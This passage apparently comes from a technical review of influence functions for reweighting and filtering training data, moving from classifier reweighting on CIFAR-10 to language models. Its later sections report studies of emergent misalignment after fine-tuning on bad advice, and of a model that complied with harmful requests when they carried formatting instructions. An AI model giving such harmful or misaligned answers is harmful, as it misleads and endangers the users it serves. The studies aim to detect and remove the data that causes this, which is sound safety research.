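The weighted score of a point is the dot product of its own gradient with $H^{-1}\sum_k p_k\nabla L(V_k,\hat\theta)$, divided by $n$. If the training gradients together span every direction in parameter space, this can be zero for every point only if

$$\sum_{k=1}^K p_k\,\nabla L(V_k,\hat\theta)=0.$$

Hu, Ho and Yu (2026) define this condition as Pareto stationarity in *A Unified Framework for Gradient Aggregation in Multi-Objective Optimization*, with class weights that add up to one. Every Pareto-optimal model satisfies it. The reverse holds only for convex losses, where a Pareto-stationary model is at least weakly optimal, meaning that no other parameters improve every class at once.

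Logistic regression has a convex loss, so if the condition holds exactly, no logistic regression with the same features has a lower loss on every class of that validation set, whatever data it was trained on. For a deep network, the condition rules out such an improvement only for small changes to the current parameters. A network with millions of parameters and 50,000 training images also fails the spanning requirement, so there may be parameter changes that would help every class but that no small reweighting of the training data can produce.

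If the validation data resemble the training data, a converged model nearly satisfies the condition without any trimming, because the gradient of the overall validation loss is already close to zero and the classes' shares of the data serve as the weights $p_k$. The check therefore mostly measures how much the validation data differ from the training data.

The check can miss wrong labels when the validation set has the same share of flipped labels as the training set. The model that fits the training data best then also fits the validation data almost as well as it can, so the vectors fall close to a line even though many training labels are wrong. The check can reveal those errors only if someone has verified that the validation labels are correct.

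A small predicted gain is poor evidence that a network has reached its ceiling if the network has memorized its training labels. Once a network has fitted all its labels, right and wrong, the gradients are tiny, so the predicted gain from any small reweighting is tiny too. Yet in the label-swap experiments, removing wrong labels from such networks' training data raised accuracy considerably.

### Why the first principal component is the wrong test

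Before reweighting the CIFAR-10 network, Nahin and colleagues checked whether its vectors lay on a hyperplane. They used principal component analysis, which finds perpendicular directions, called components, and ranks them by how much the vectors vary along each. The first component explained more than 20% of the variance in every case they targeted. They concluded that the vectors did not fit a hyperplane and that the model had room to improve.

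That conclusion does not follow from the figure. Ten-dimensional vectors on a hyperplane can still vary in nine directions, so the first component can explain anywhere from 1/9 (11%) to 100% of the variance, and a share above 20% is compatible with a hyperplane. With two classes, the first component always explains at least half the variance, so this test would indicate room to improve in every two-class problem, even when the vectors lie exactly on $y=-x$ and the first component explains 100%. For the four points A to D, where a joint gain does exist, it explains 94%.

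A hyperplane shows up in the *smallest* component, which explains none of the variance if the vectors lie exactly on one. Even a zero there isn't enough, for two reasons:

- The direction of that component gives the class weights, which must not have mixed signs. If the third score always equals the sum of the other two, the vectors lie on a plane with weights (1, 1, −1). A point with scores (−1, −1, −2) fits on that plane and harms all three classes.
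- The hyperplane has to pass through the origin. Principal component analysis normally subtracts the average vector first, which makes no difference when the scores add up to zero but can matter when training is unfinished.

The ResNet-9 probably had room to improve, because Nahin and colleagues applied the method after 10 and 15 of the 25 scheduled training passes. But the share explained by the first component is not evidence of this.

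### Measuring the remaining room

A better test looks directly for the class weights that come closest to satisfying Gordan's condition. Among all non-negative weights that add up to one, it finds those with the smallest root mean square of the weighted scores:

$$r=\min_{p}\;\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big(\sum_{k=1}^K p_k s_{ik}\Big)^2}.$$

At the ceiling, $r$ is zero. Multi-task learning, which trains one model on several tasks, uses a similar calculation on the task gradients. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey, notes that this calculation stays small even for a huge model, because it has one unknown per task. For a classifier, it has one unknown per class, so ten for CIFAR-10.

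The value of $r$ also gives a predicted gain. If the training weights change by a root mean square of $\delta$, the largest fall in loss that every class can have at once, according to the scores, is $n\,\delta\,r$. For points A to D, the best class weights are about 0.55 and 0.45, and $r$ is 0.57 thousandths. Changing the training weights by 10% could therefore lower both losses by about $4\times0.1\times0.57=0.23$ thousandths. The best change removes weight mostly from B and a little from A, and adds weight to C and D.

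On real data $r$ is never exactly zero, because each class's validation gradient comes from a limited number of examples. To check whether a nonzero $r$ reflects real room for improvement, a practitioner can find the best weight changes using one half of the validation set and compute their predicted gains on the other half. If the gains disappear on the second half, $r$ was measuring noise.

If the model already handles a class almost perfectly, that class's scores are all close to zero, so placing all the class weight on it makes $r$ small regardless of the other classes. The practitioner can leave that class out of the calculation, look for gains in the others, and then check that those gains do not harm it.

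### From influence vectors to training weights

Nahin and colleagues use the vectors to choose new weights for the training points. Their method, PARETO-LP-GA, combines a linear program with a genetic search. A linear program maximizes a weighted sum of unknowns within limits that are also weighted sums. The user picks a set $T$ of target classes, and the program looks for the largest predicted improvement in those classes that keeps each class $k$ above a threshold $\alpha_k$. With $u_i$ for the new weight of point $i$ and 1 for its normal weight, this can be written as

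$$\max_u\;\sum_{k\in T}\sum_i (u_i-1)\,s_{ik}\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_i(u_i-1)\,s_{ik}\ge\alpha_k\ \text{ for every class } k.$$

A threshold of zero allows no predicted loss for a class, and a slightly negative one allows a small loss.

The weights also need limits, or the program may have no solution. If some change in the weights gives a predicted gain without breaking a threshold of zero, doubling the change doubles the gain, and so on forever. Three limits are useful:

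- **No weight below zero.** A negative weight would reward the model for getting an example wrong, and the loss on that example can grow without end. Li and Liu impose this limit to keep training stable.
- **A maximum for each weight.** Otherwise the program could put most of the training effort into a few images.
- **A cap on the total change.** The scores are derivatives, and Koh, Ang and colleagues, in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, note that the approximation is guaranteed to be accurate only for sufficiently small changes to the model.

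The cap is important because without it, the program would make a large change, deleting or doubling almost every image. A linear program has a best solution at a corner of the allowed region. With weights between 0 and 2, ten thresholds and no cap, at most ten of the 50,000 images would have a weight strictly between 0 and 2 at such a corner.

Li and Liu built these concerns into an earlier linear program for fairness. It only lowers weights, and finds the smallest total reduction that closes the predicted fairness gap without raising the predicted loss. If no reduction can close the gap, a second program narrows it as much as possible while limiting the total reduction to a set share of the training data. Li and Liu also tighten or loosen the constraints based on validation results, since the predictions become less accurate as the total change grows.

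The genetic search in PARETO-LP-GA plays a similar role. It keeps 24 candidate sets of thresholds and improves them over 20 iterations:

1. For each candidate, solve the linear program to get a weight for every training point.
2. Train the network for one pass with those weights and measure the accuracy of each class.
3. Reject the candidate if accuracy on a target class has not risen. Otherwise, mark it down for losses in the other classes.
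4. Form the next 24 candidates from the six best, six altered copies of good ones, six combinations of earlier candidates and six random ones.

The search can take up to 480 training passes to produce one improved pass. Full training takes only 25 passes, so the same compute is enough for about 19 complete training runs. The marking in step 3 discourages losses in other classes but does not prevent them, so the result may not be a Pareto improvement.

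### Do the vectors predict what happens to each class?

Nahin and colleagues first looked at the vectors on artificial data. For the 700 correctly labeled points whose classes no straight line can separate, the vectors fell roughly on a straight line, as the criterion requires. In the set with 70 flipped labels, most of the mislabeled points had negative scores for both classes. The theory predicts both patterns for logistic regression, so they confirm that the calculation works. But the straight line is weak evidence of anything more, because a converged logistic regression should produce one whenever the validation data resemble the training data.

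The test on real data used two image datasets, CIFAR-10 and STL-10, and two text datasets, Emotion and AG News. Nahin and colleagues computed the vectors with EK-FAC, the Hessian approximation for large networks. For each class, they removed the top 10% of helpful points, retrained the model and measured every class's accuracy, then did the same with the top 10% of harmful points. Removing helpful points lowered the target class's accuracy, and removing harmful ones raised it. Across all classes on CIFAR-10 and Emotion, the rank correlation between summed scores and changes in accuracy was above 0.8. On AG News, ignoring the sign, it was 0.75 for the helpful points and 0.92 for the harmful ones.

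That is much better agreement than most tests of single points in deep networks have found, and it supports using the vectors to predict large exchanges between classes. But part of the agreement may reflect class sizes. The points that helped a class came mainly from that class, and those that harmed it came from others. A network trained on fewer cat images will label fewer images as cats, whichever ones were removed. This lowers its accuracy on cats and tends to raise it on similar animals. Removing the same number of random images from each class would have separated this effect from the effect of the scores, but Nahin and colleagues did not include that comparison.

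The ceiling criterion also requires more precision than this test measured. It depends on combinations in which large effects on different classes nearly cancel, and a correlation driven by large effects is weak evidence that the small remainder has the right sign.

### Reweighting on CIFAR-10

Nahin and colleagues then tried to improve chosen classes of the CIFAR-10 network. In "direct improvement", they targeted airplanes and birds in the pass after epoch 10. In "course correction", they replaced the 16th pass, in which dogs, horses and trucks had lost accuracy, with a weighted pass that targeted those three classes. The table gives accuracy in percent.

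| Class | Epoch 10 | Weighted epoch 11 | Epoch 15 | Ordinary epoch 16 | Weighted epoch 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 69.9 | 81.1 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 88.9 |
| Automobile | 88.8 | 88.1 | 86.6 | 86.8 | 87.0 |
| Bird | 66.7 | 74.3 | 65.1 | 74.1 | 73.6 |
| Cat | 64.7 | 63.2 | 58.2 | 67.8 | 67.7 |
| Deer | 72.9 | 72.0 | 72.9 | 78.3 | 78.5 |
| Dog | 75.5 | 75.5 | 82.1 | 78.5 | 79.8 |
| Frog | 80.2 | 84.5 | 85.9 | 85.9 | 85.5 |
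| Horse | 84.9 | 84.8 | 88.5 | 83.7 | 84.8 |
| Ship | 94.8 | 92.0 | 90.9 | 92.9 | 91.7 |
| Truck | 81.7 | 81.8 | 91.7 | 86.4 | 88.8 |
| Average | 78.0 | 79.7 | 81.0 | 82.2 | 82.6 |

Direct improvement raised accuracy by 11.2 percentage points on airplanes and 7.6 on birds. (Nahin and colleagues report these gains as 16% and 11%, relative to the starting accuracy.) It was not a Pareto improvement, because automobiles, cats, deer, horses and ships all lost accuracy. The largest loss, 2.8 points for ships, was smaller than either target's gain. Cats, which were not a target, started with the lowest accuracy and lost 1.5 points.

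It is also unclear how much of the gain came from the weights, because the comparison doesn't include an epoch 11 trained without them. The weighted epoch 11 raised average accuracy by 1.7 points, but ordinary training between epochs 15 and 16 also raised it by about 1.2 points, and raised accuracy on cats and birds by 9 points or more.

Course correction did only slightly better than an ordinary pass. Its weighted pass was 0.4 points more accurate on average and 1.1 to 2.4 points more accurate on the three targets. All three still ended below their accuracy at epoch 15. Trucks, for example, had lost 5.3 points and regained 2.4. Birds, cats, frogs and ships did worse than after the ordinary pass, and ships again lost the most, at 1.2 points.

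Each column gives a single figure per class, with no spread over repeated runs. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images per class, so an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of about 1.3 points from the choice of images alone. The differences in course correction are about that size. Comparing two networks on the same images removes some of this noise, but not the variation between training runs.

The genetic search can also inflate the results because it picks the best of up to 480 trained candidates. If it scored them on the same images used for the final results, some improvement would appear even if the weights didn't help. The settings also list a learning rate of 0.4 for ordinary training on CIFAR-10 and 0.0001 for PARETO-LP-GA. If the weighted passes used the lower rate, the smaller steps could explain some of the difference.

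The two consecutive rounds on CIFAR-10 described earlier are stronger evidence, because ordinary training from the same starting point did much worse. An even fairer control would be to run ordinary training the same number of times and keep the best run.

Nahin and colleagues chose CIFAR-10 because accuracy shifts a lot between its classes during training and still has room to improve. On the two text collections, the model passed 90% accuracy in every class within one epoch. But if the check for a ceiling happens in the middle of training, room to improve may just mean that training isn't finished. Yang and colleagues also warn that the gradients of an undertrained model can be too noisy to rank training points correctly. Checking the finished model would be more informative for someone deciding whether to keep removing data.

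### Other limits on performance

A classifier's performance ceiling on a given training set can be well below the best accuracy that any classifier could reach. Logistic regression probably hit such a ceiling on the 700 points that no straight line can separate. *Performance Limits*, part of the documentation for the data-analysis tool DataEval, describes the limit for any classifier as the Bayes error rate, the expected error of the optimal classifier. If 30% of the emails with a certain wording are spam and nothing else distinguishes them, even the optimal filter gets 30% of those emails wrong.

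The effect of collecting more data also has to be estimated separately. DataEval does this by training on growing shares of the data, such as 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, and fitting a curve that projects accuracy for larger sets. Influence vectors cannot replace this estimate because they describe only points already in the training set. New images can move a deep network's parameters in directions that no reweighting of the existing images allows. A logistic regression that meets the condition exactly has less to gain from new data, since no parameters would lower its loss on every validation class at once. Better features or a different type of model are more promising in that case.

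The condition also concerns loss, while most users care about accuracy. Making the model slightly more confident on examples it already gets right lowers the loss without correcting any errors. Conversely, a small shift of the decision boundary can fix errors in every class but still raise the loss of one class, if it makes the model more confident in a few of its remaining mistakes. Accuracy can therefore sometimes improve in every class after the model has reached its ceiling on loss.

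A model can be at the ceiling and still be useless. The survey of mathematical programming notes that a Pareto solution may be unacceptable on a critical task. For example, a spam filter that lets every email through makes no mistakes on legitimate mail, and any change that catches spam may also block some legitimate mail. The user has to decide which trade-off is acceptable, and can set a minimum accuracy for each class before looking for better weights.

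## Removing training data from language models by influence

Using influence scores to remove examples from a language model's training set raises two problems that hardly matter for a small classifier. The gradients are too large to store, and validation loss is often a poor measure of the behavior the practitioner wants to change, such as how often the model gives dangerous advice.

### Smaller gradients

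In a model with 7 billion parameters, the gradient of a single training example takes up about 14 gigabytes at 16-bit precision. The gradients of 5,900 examples take up more than 80 terabytes.

Fine-tuning with LoRA makes this much easier, because only the small added matrices change. In *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025) computed scores from about 1.2 million adapter weights, 0.12% of the model. Ignoring the other weights loses little, since they stay frozen no matter which examples are removed.

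Random projection shrinks the gradients further by multiplying each one by a fixed matrix of random numbers, which can turn millions of entries into a few hundred. The dot products between gradients stay roughly the same because the random errors mostly cancel. With 256 entries, the cosine of the angle between two gradients typically changes by about $1/\sqrt{256}$, or 0.06. That is accurate enough to find strongly related examples but not to rank examples with nearly equal scores.

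A program that computes scores during training can avoid storing gradients. In a linear layer, the gradient for one token is the outer product of the layer's input $a$ and the error signal $b$ at its output, so the dot product of two such gradients is $(a_1^\top a_2)(b_1^\top b_2)$. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this takes about 2,000 multiplications instead of a million.

### Which layers to use

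Another way to save computation is to score examples with only some of the layers. In 2022, Yeh and colleagues recommended using the word embeddings, the model's first layer, because gradients from different examples cancel out less there. In *First is Not Really Better Than Last* (2025), Vitel and Chhabra tested this on four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. They added errors to eight language-understanding data sets, removed the 30% of examples with the most negative scores, and retrained with ten random seeds. They found little or no correlation between how much the gradients canceled in a layer and accuracy after removal.

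The best layers depended on the model. For Mistral 7B, early and middle attention layers usually worked best, and accuracy was 10–15% higher than with the worst layer, usually the classification head at the end. For the much smaller RoBERTa-Large, later attention layers worked best. For Llama-3.2 1B, no choice of layer beat random removal, even when many of the mislabeled examples were identified by their scores. Mislabeled examples were concentrated at both ends of that model's ranking, so many of them were ranked as the most helpful.

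How the scores were combined also mattered. The usual method averages them over validation examples and layers, so one huge score can outweigh many small ones. If four validation examples give a training point scores of −1, −1, −1 and +10, the average is +1.75 and the point is kept. Keeping it is right if the +10 is accurate, but in a deep network that score may well be an error.

Vitel and Chhabra therefore replace averaging with voting in each layer. To remove $k$ points, they give $k$ votes from each validation example to the training point with the most negative score, $k-1$ to the next, and so on, then remove the points with the most votes. Voting improved accuracy for TracIn and DataInf on most data sets but lowered it for cosine similarity. It also moved TracIn on Mistral's classification head from 12th place to joint first among the combinations of method and layer, so that layer's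 poor results were partly due to averaging.

### A behavior as the target

An influence function can estimate how removing a training example would change any quantity that has a gradient. For a behavior such as giving dangerous advice, the simplest quantity to use is the loss on one bad answer, but the loss on a long answer also depends on its grammar, topic and style. *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution* (2025) reports that tracing unsafe answers directly to training data often fails because benign examples influence those answers too.

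Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, cancel out what good and bad answers have in common. They sample ten answers to each of 44 questions, and another language model rates each answer from 0 (misaligned, or contrary to human values) to 9 (aligned). With $s_{qj}$ for the rating of answer $y_{qj}$ to question $q$, and $\bar s_q$ for the question's average rating, the gradient of the target is proportional to

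$$\sum_q\sum_{j=1}^{10}(\bar s_q-s_{qj})\,\nabla\log p(y_{qj}\mid q).$$

If one answer is rated 8 and another 2, with an average of 5, their weights are −3 and +3. Anything that affects the probability of both answers equally, such as writing in English, drops out. This gradient replaces the validation gradient in the influence formula, so a negative score means that removing the example should make bad answers less likely. (Paulo and colleagues use the opposite sign.)

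*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) instead defines the target using a direction inside the network, a vector $v$ that can represent a trait such as "evil" or flattery. The activations $a(x)$ are the numbers that a layer computes for an input $x$. The target is $v^\top a(x)$, which measures how strongly the trait is active on a test input.

This also leads to two approximations that need no gradients. The vector filter computes $v^\top a(z)$ for each training example $z$ and removes the examples with the highest values. The projection difference first subtracts the activations for the model's own answer to the same prompt, so an example scores above zero only if it shows more of the trait than the model's answer does.

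### Preference pairs, reasoning problems and videos

The clearest test of removing data to improve quality uses preference data, which is pairs of answers labeled with the one people preferred. A reward model learns to predict these labels, and developers use it to train other models. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias trained a reward model from Llama-3.2 1B on about 8,500 pairs of short summaries and scored each pair by its influence on 100 validation pairs.

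Removing the 10% of training examples with the most harmful scores raised accuracy by at most 1.5% over training on the full set, a difference that was not statistically significant. The test set had 1,000 pairs, so the standard error of each accuracy figure was about as large as the gain. Removing 15% of the data left accuracy about the same as with the full set, so the scores at least identified examples that were not needed to maintain accuracy.

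Gradient similarity, which leaves out the Hessian, did about as well as random removal at finding harmful pairs, but it was better than influence at finding helpful ones. Removing the top 30% by gradient similarity reduced the reward model's accuracy to chance, while removing the top 30% by influence left it at about 56%. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias had left out the original posts to save computation, so the model had to judge summaries without seeing what they summarized. This may have limited how much cleaner data could help.

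In *Influence Functions for Efficient Data Selection in Reasoning*, Humane, Cudrano and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on LIMO, a small collection of math problems with worked solutions. They identified the validation questions whose answers changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong. They then removed the 10% of training examples that contributed little to the new correct answers and strongly supported the new wrong ones. The table shows percent accuracy on three math tests.

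| Training data | GSM8K | OlympiadBench | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of LIMO | 77.2 | 6.9 | 8.1 |
| 10% removed at random | 78.4 | 8.7 | 10.9 |
| 10% removed by text similarity | 80.2 | 8.8 | 8.1 |
| 10% removed by perplexity | 80.5 | 8.0 | 7.8 |
| 10% removed by influence | 81.1 | 8.8 | 11.6 |

Perplexity measures how poorly the model predicts a text. Removal by influence did best or tied for best on all three tests, but random removal achieved much of the same gain over training on the full data. On OlympiadBench, for example, random removal raised accuracy by 1.8 points, and removal by influence raised it by only 0.1 points more. Each row comes from one training run, so differences this small could be noise.

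Both experiments set the number of removals in advance. Nahin, Askari and colleagues (2026), in *SAFELENS*, instead let the signs of the scores decide, as in the original trimming rule. They wanted to train a system that flags unsafe videos, and found many wrong labels in the public part of SafeWatch, a data set with mostly automatic labels. Using TracIn on the last layer of a small vision-language model, they kept a video only if it met two conditions:

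- Its average score on validation videos of its own class was positive.
- Its average score on all validation videos was not negative.

This is much stricter than the rule in Nahin's earlier work, which removed only points with negative scores for every class. The filter kept 48,337 of the roughly 130,000 videos in the public part, so it removed well over half. Some of the removed videos were probably good, since even clean data have negative scores.

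The finished system, SafeLens, reached an average accuracy of 76.7% on a separate test set of AI-generated videos, compared with 59.5% for a larger model built for the original data set. The difference can't all be credited to the filter, because SafeLens also uses added reasoning traces, image captions and a separate classifier. But Nahin, Askari and colleagues report that the same system worked better when trained on the filtered videos than on the unfiltered ones.

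### Negative value in a pretraining corpus

Pretraining, in which a language model learns from a huge general collection of text, is much harder to study by retraining. In *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024) therefore score the data during training. They use the Shapley value from game theory, which divides a total gain among contributors by averaging what each one adds to every possible group of the others. Here the gain is the drop in validation loss in one training step, and the contributors are the examples in that step's batch.

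If a curve with constant second derivative approximates the loss, the Shapley value has an exact formula. With $B$ for the batch, $H_v$ for the Hessian of the validation loss, and a step that adds up the batch's gradients, example $z$ receives

$$\eta\,\nabla L(v,\theta)^\top\nabla L(z,\theta)-\frac{\eta^2}{2}\,\nabla L(z,\theta)^\top H_v\sum_{z_j\in B}\nabla L(z_j,\theta).$$

The first term is the TracIn score for the step, and the second accounts for overlap between examples. Suppose the model is a single number that starts at 0, the validation value is 1, and the batch has two copies of the training value 1. With half the squared error as the loss and a step size of 0.5, the step moves the model to 1 and lowers the validation loss by 0.5. TracIn gives each copy a score of 0.5, so the scores add up to 1, twice the actual reduction. The full formula gives each copy 0.25. If the batch had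 only one copy, that copy would receive 0.375.

Wang, Mittal and colleagues trained GPT-2 small, an early language model, on about 10 billion tokens from the Pile, a public text collection that had already been cleaned several times. About 16% of the texts had a negative total value. A new model trained without them needed about 25% fewer training steps to reach a test loss of 3.75. Values calculated without the second term gave a similar speedup, and influence functions gave a slightly smaller one.

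Text counted as harmful based on the Pile's validation set, so some of the 16% may be good text of a kind that is rare in that set. A text's value also changes during training. For a validation text about math, general web pages helped in the first few steps, then briefly did harm, then made almost no difference. A total over the whole run doesn't show these changes, and removing a text also removes its early benefit.

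Computing the simpler scores added almost no time to training, and computing the full version about doubled it. The cleaned data are available only after a complete run, so the method takes longer overall for a single model and saves time only if the scores are reused for further runs.

### Removing the most influential bad advice

Fine-tuning a language model on bad data about one narrow subject, such as wrong career advice, can make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. In September 2026, Paulo and colleagues at the nonprofit research group EleutherAI asked whether all the bad examples contribute equally to this effect. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open language model, on 5,900 examples of wrong career advice. Afterward, about 45% of its answers to 44 test questions were misaligned.

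They then removed 20% of the examples and retrained 12 times per condition, with four random initializations and three orders of the data. For comparison, they ranked the examples with WildGuard, a classifier that judges from the text alone whether a question or answer is harmful. The table gives the share of misaligned answers after retraining.

| Examples removed | Ranked by EK-FAC influence | Ranked by WildGuard |
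|---|---|---|
| The 20% ranked most harmful | about 40% | no significant change |
| The 20% ranked least harmful | almost 55% | about 47% |

Removing a random 20% of the training data barely changed the rate. Gradient similarity worked almost as well as EK-FAC, while an example's loss and length were poor guides to which examples to remove. The scores came from the same questions as the final test, which could have inflated the effect, but scores from only half the questions worked about equally well.

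The drop from 45% to 40% is real but small, and the model is still badly misaligned. Even examples with low influence are unsafe. Fine-tuning on a random 5% of the data produced about as much misalignment as using the full set, and the 5% with the least harmful influence scores still gave a misalignment rate of about 20%, whereas over 95% of the model's answers had been aligned before fine-tuning. Someone who knows that a whole data set is bad advice should therefore discard all of it.

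Removing the least harmful fifth of the examples raised the rate by almost 10 points, probably because those examples had diluted the others. Many of them are merely unhelpful, such as one that recommends a beginner's course to an engineer with 14 years of experience. The top-ranked examples are absurd and confident. One tells a landscaper to prepare for a career in interior design by spending six months watching home renovation shows. Influence correlated with ratings of how wrong and how overconfident the advice was, but choosing examples by these ratings had less effect than choosing them by influence.

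Part of the difference comes from how much the model learns from each example. After training on only the least influential 20% of examples, the model gave bad career advice slightly less than 80% of the time, compared with about 95% after training on all of them.

### Scores from another model

Scoring data once and reusing the results for other models would save a lot of computation. Paulo and colleagues tested this with models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families. On wrong car advice, the rank correlation between two models' scores was mostly between 0.3 and 0.6. On career and education advice, some correlations were negative. Scores from two training runs of the same model correlated much more strongly, at 0.75 to 0.85.

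Retraining gave somewhat better results. Scores from another model still separated more harmful examples from less harmful ones, but using them usually changed the misalignment rate less than using the model's own scores. Scores did not clearly transfer better between models from the same family than between models from different families.

Humane and colleagues also used their Llama scores to choose training data for a Qwen model that was already strong at math. No method was consistently best. Training on the full data set gave the best result on OlympiadBench, while removing data at random gave the best result on AIME24, another math test. Computing scores with the model one intends to train is therefore safer.

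### Directions and probes

Kowal and colleagues compared their methods on four data sets, each half benign and half bad: misaligned opinions, medical advice, insecure code and math mistakes. After removing the top-ranked examples and retraining, their concept scores reduced the "evil" trait more reliably than ordinary influence functions did. The vector filter was competitive on opinions and medical advice, which resemble the test questions. But it sometimes failed completely on the math mistakes, which do not look evil even if training on them changes the model's character.

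The filter did better on OASST1, a collection of real conversations in which 2–3% of the messages are toxic. Training on all of the English data raised an instruction-following score from 38 to 67, but also raised the evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the 5% of the data that the vector filter ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score and an evil score of 0.8. Since the full data did little harm, the more useful result may be that 5% of it was enough to match the full gain in instruction following.

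Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, studied a fault that arose by accident in training. OLMo 2 7B refused certain harmful requests until its developers trained it on 378,000 preference pairs. Afterward, it often complied if the request included a formatting instruction, such as a word limit. They built a probe, a direction in the model's activations, from the difference between the model's answers before and after this training. They then ranked the pairs by how closely the difference between the preferred and rejected answers matched that direction.

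Removing the top 30,000 pairs, 8% of the data, and retraining reduced harmful compliance by 63% without worsening the model's results on tests of math, instruction-following or needless refusals. In many of these pairs, the preferred answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused. Swapping the labels instead reduced compliance by 78% but made the model slightly worse at math. This fits the earlier finding that relabeling has a larger effect than deletion.

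The probe beat both a gradient method and a language model that rated how toxic the answers were, except when the smallest number of pairs was removed. Removing the data from the four worst of the twenty language models that had written the answers was even simpler and worked best, reducing harmful compliance by 84%.

### Influence against a content classifier

Whether influence beats a classifier depends partly on how much of the bad data is removed. Paulo and colleagues also trained on an equal mix of good and bad advice. WildGuard distinguished the two almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9998, compared with 0.917 for EK-FAC. Yet removing 20% of the data with EK-FAC led to a slightly lower misalignment rate than removing 20% with WildGuard. Both methods removed almost only bad advice but left most of it in the data, so the choice of which bad examples to remove mattered more.

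The result reverses when each method can remove at least as many examples as there are harmful ones. The report *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* describes a test with 6,000 examples of risky financial advice and 6,000 ordinary conversations. Each method removed 6,000 examples before retraining.

| Method | Share of the risky advice removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
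|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0% | 18.7% |
| Random | 50% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC influence | 71% | 12.2% |
| Change in activations | 68% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76% | 2.7% |
| Language model as judge | 97% | 0.0% |

The judge read each example and left only 163 pieces of risky advice. EK-FAC left about 1,750 and did little better than random removal, since a few hundred bad examples can be enough to misalign a model. The activation method removed slightly less of the risky advice than EK-FAC but halved the remaining misalignment, so EK-FAC did not pick the most damaging examples here. The target may be one reason, since Paulo and colleagues had contrasted good and bad answers to the same question.

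Influence scores also tend to take more computation. Kowal and colleagues needed 1,161 seconds to score 1,000 examples with influence functions, not counting the time to invert the Hessian, compared with 142 seconds for the projection difference and 57 for the vector filter. Xiao and Aranguri estimated the cost of scoring the 378,000 preference pairs at about $30 with the probe, $320 with the gradient method and $500 with the judge.

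The $30 does not include building the probe, which involved sampling 100 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, with and without formatting instructions, from the model before and after training. A language model then had to rate about 3.2 million answers, several times as many as the preference data contain. Having a language model judge the preference data directly is therefore not always more expensive than using a probe, especially for a single behavior.

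A content classifier is the better first choice when a person or a language model can recognize the bad examples, because it can find nearly all of them and its decisions are easy to check. Influence is more useful when the examples all look equally bad or when the harm isn't visible in the text. Even then, gradient similarity may do almost as well as EK-FAC with much less computation.

### Behaviors that removal does not reach

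Neither approach works if a behavior does not come from particular examples. *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* also reports attempts to remove ordinary assistant habits, such as telling users that their feelings are valid. The researchers fine-tuned a partly trained OLMo 3 on 25,000 examples, removed the 10% or 25% that each method ranked highest for a habit, and retrained. The methods included EK-FAC, probes and a language-model judge, and for most habits none of them beat random removal.

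Fewer than 0.2% of the examples contained both "valid" and a word such as "feeling", so removing 10% should have been more than enough if those examples were the cause. But training on coding problems alone brought out most of the same habits. The researchers' best guess is that the model learned these habits in earlier training, and that almost any fine-tuning as an assistant brings them out. Refusing harmful requests was the main exception, which fits Xiao and Aranguri's success in restoring refusals by removing preference pairs.
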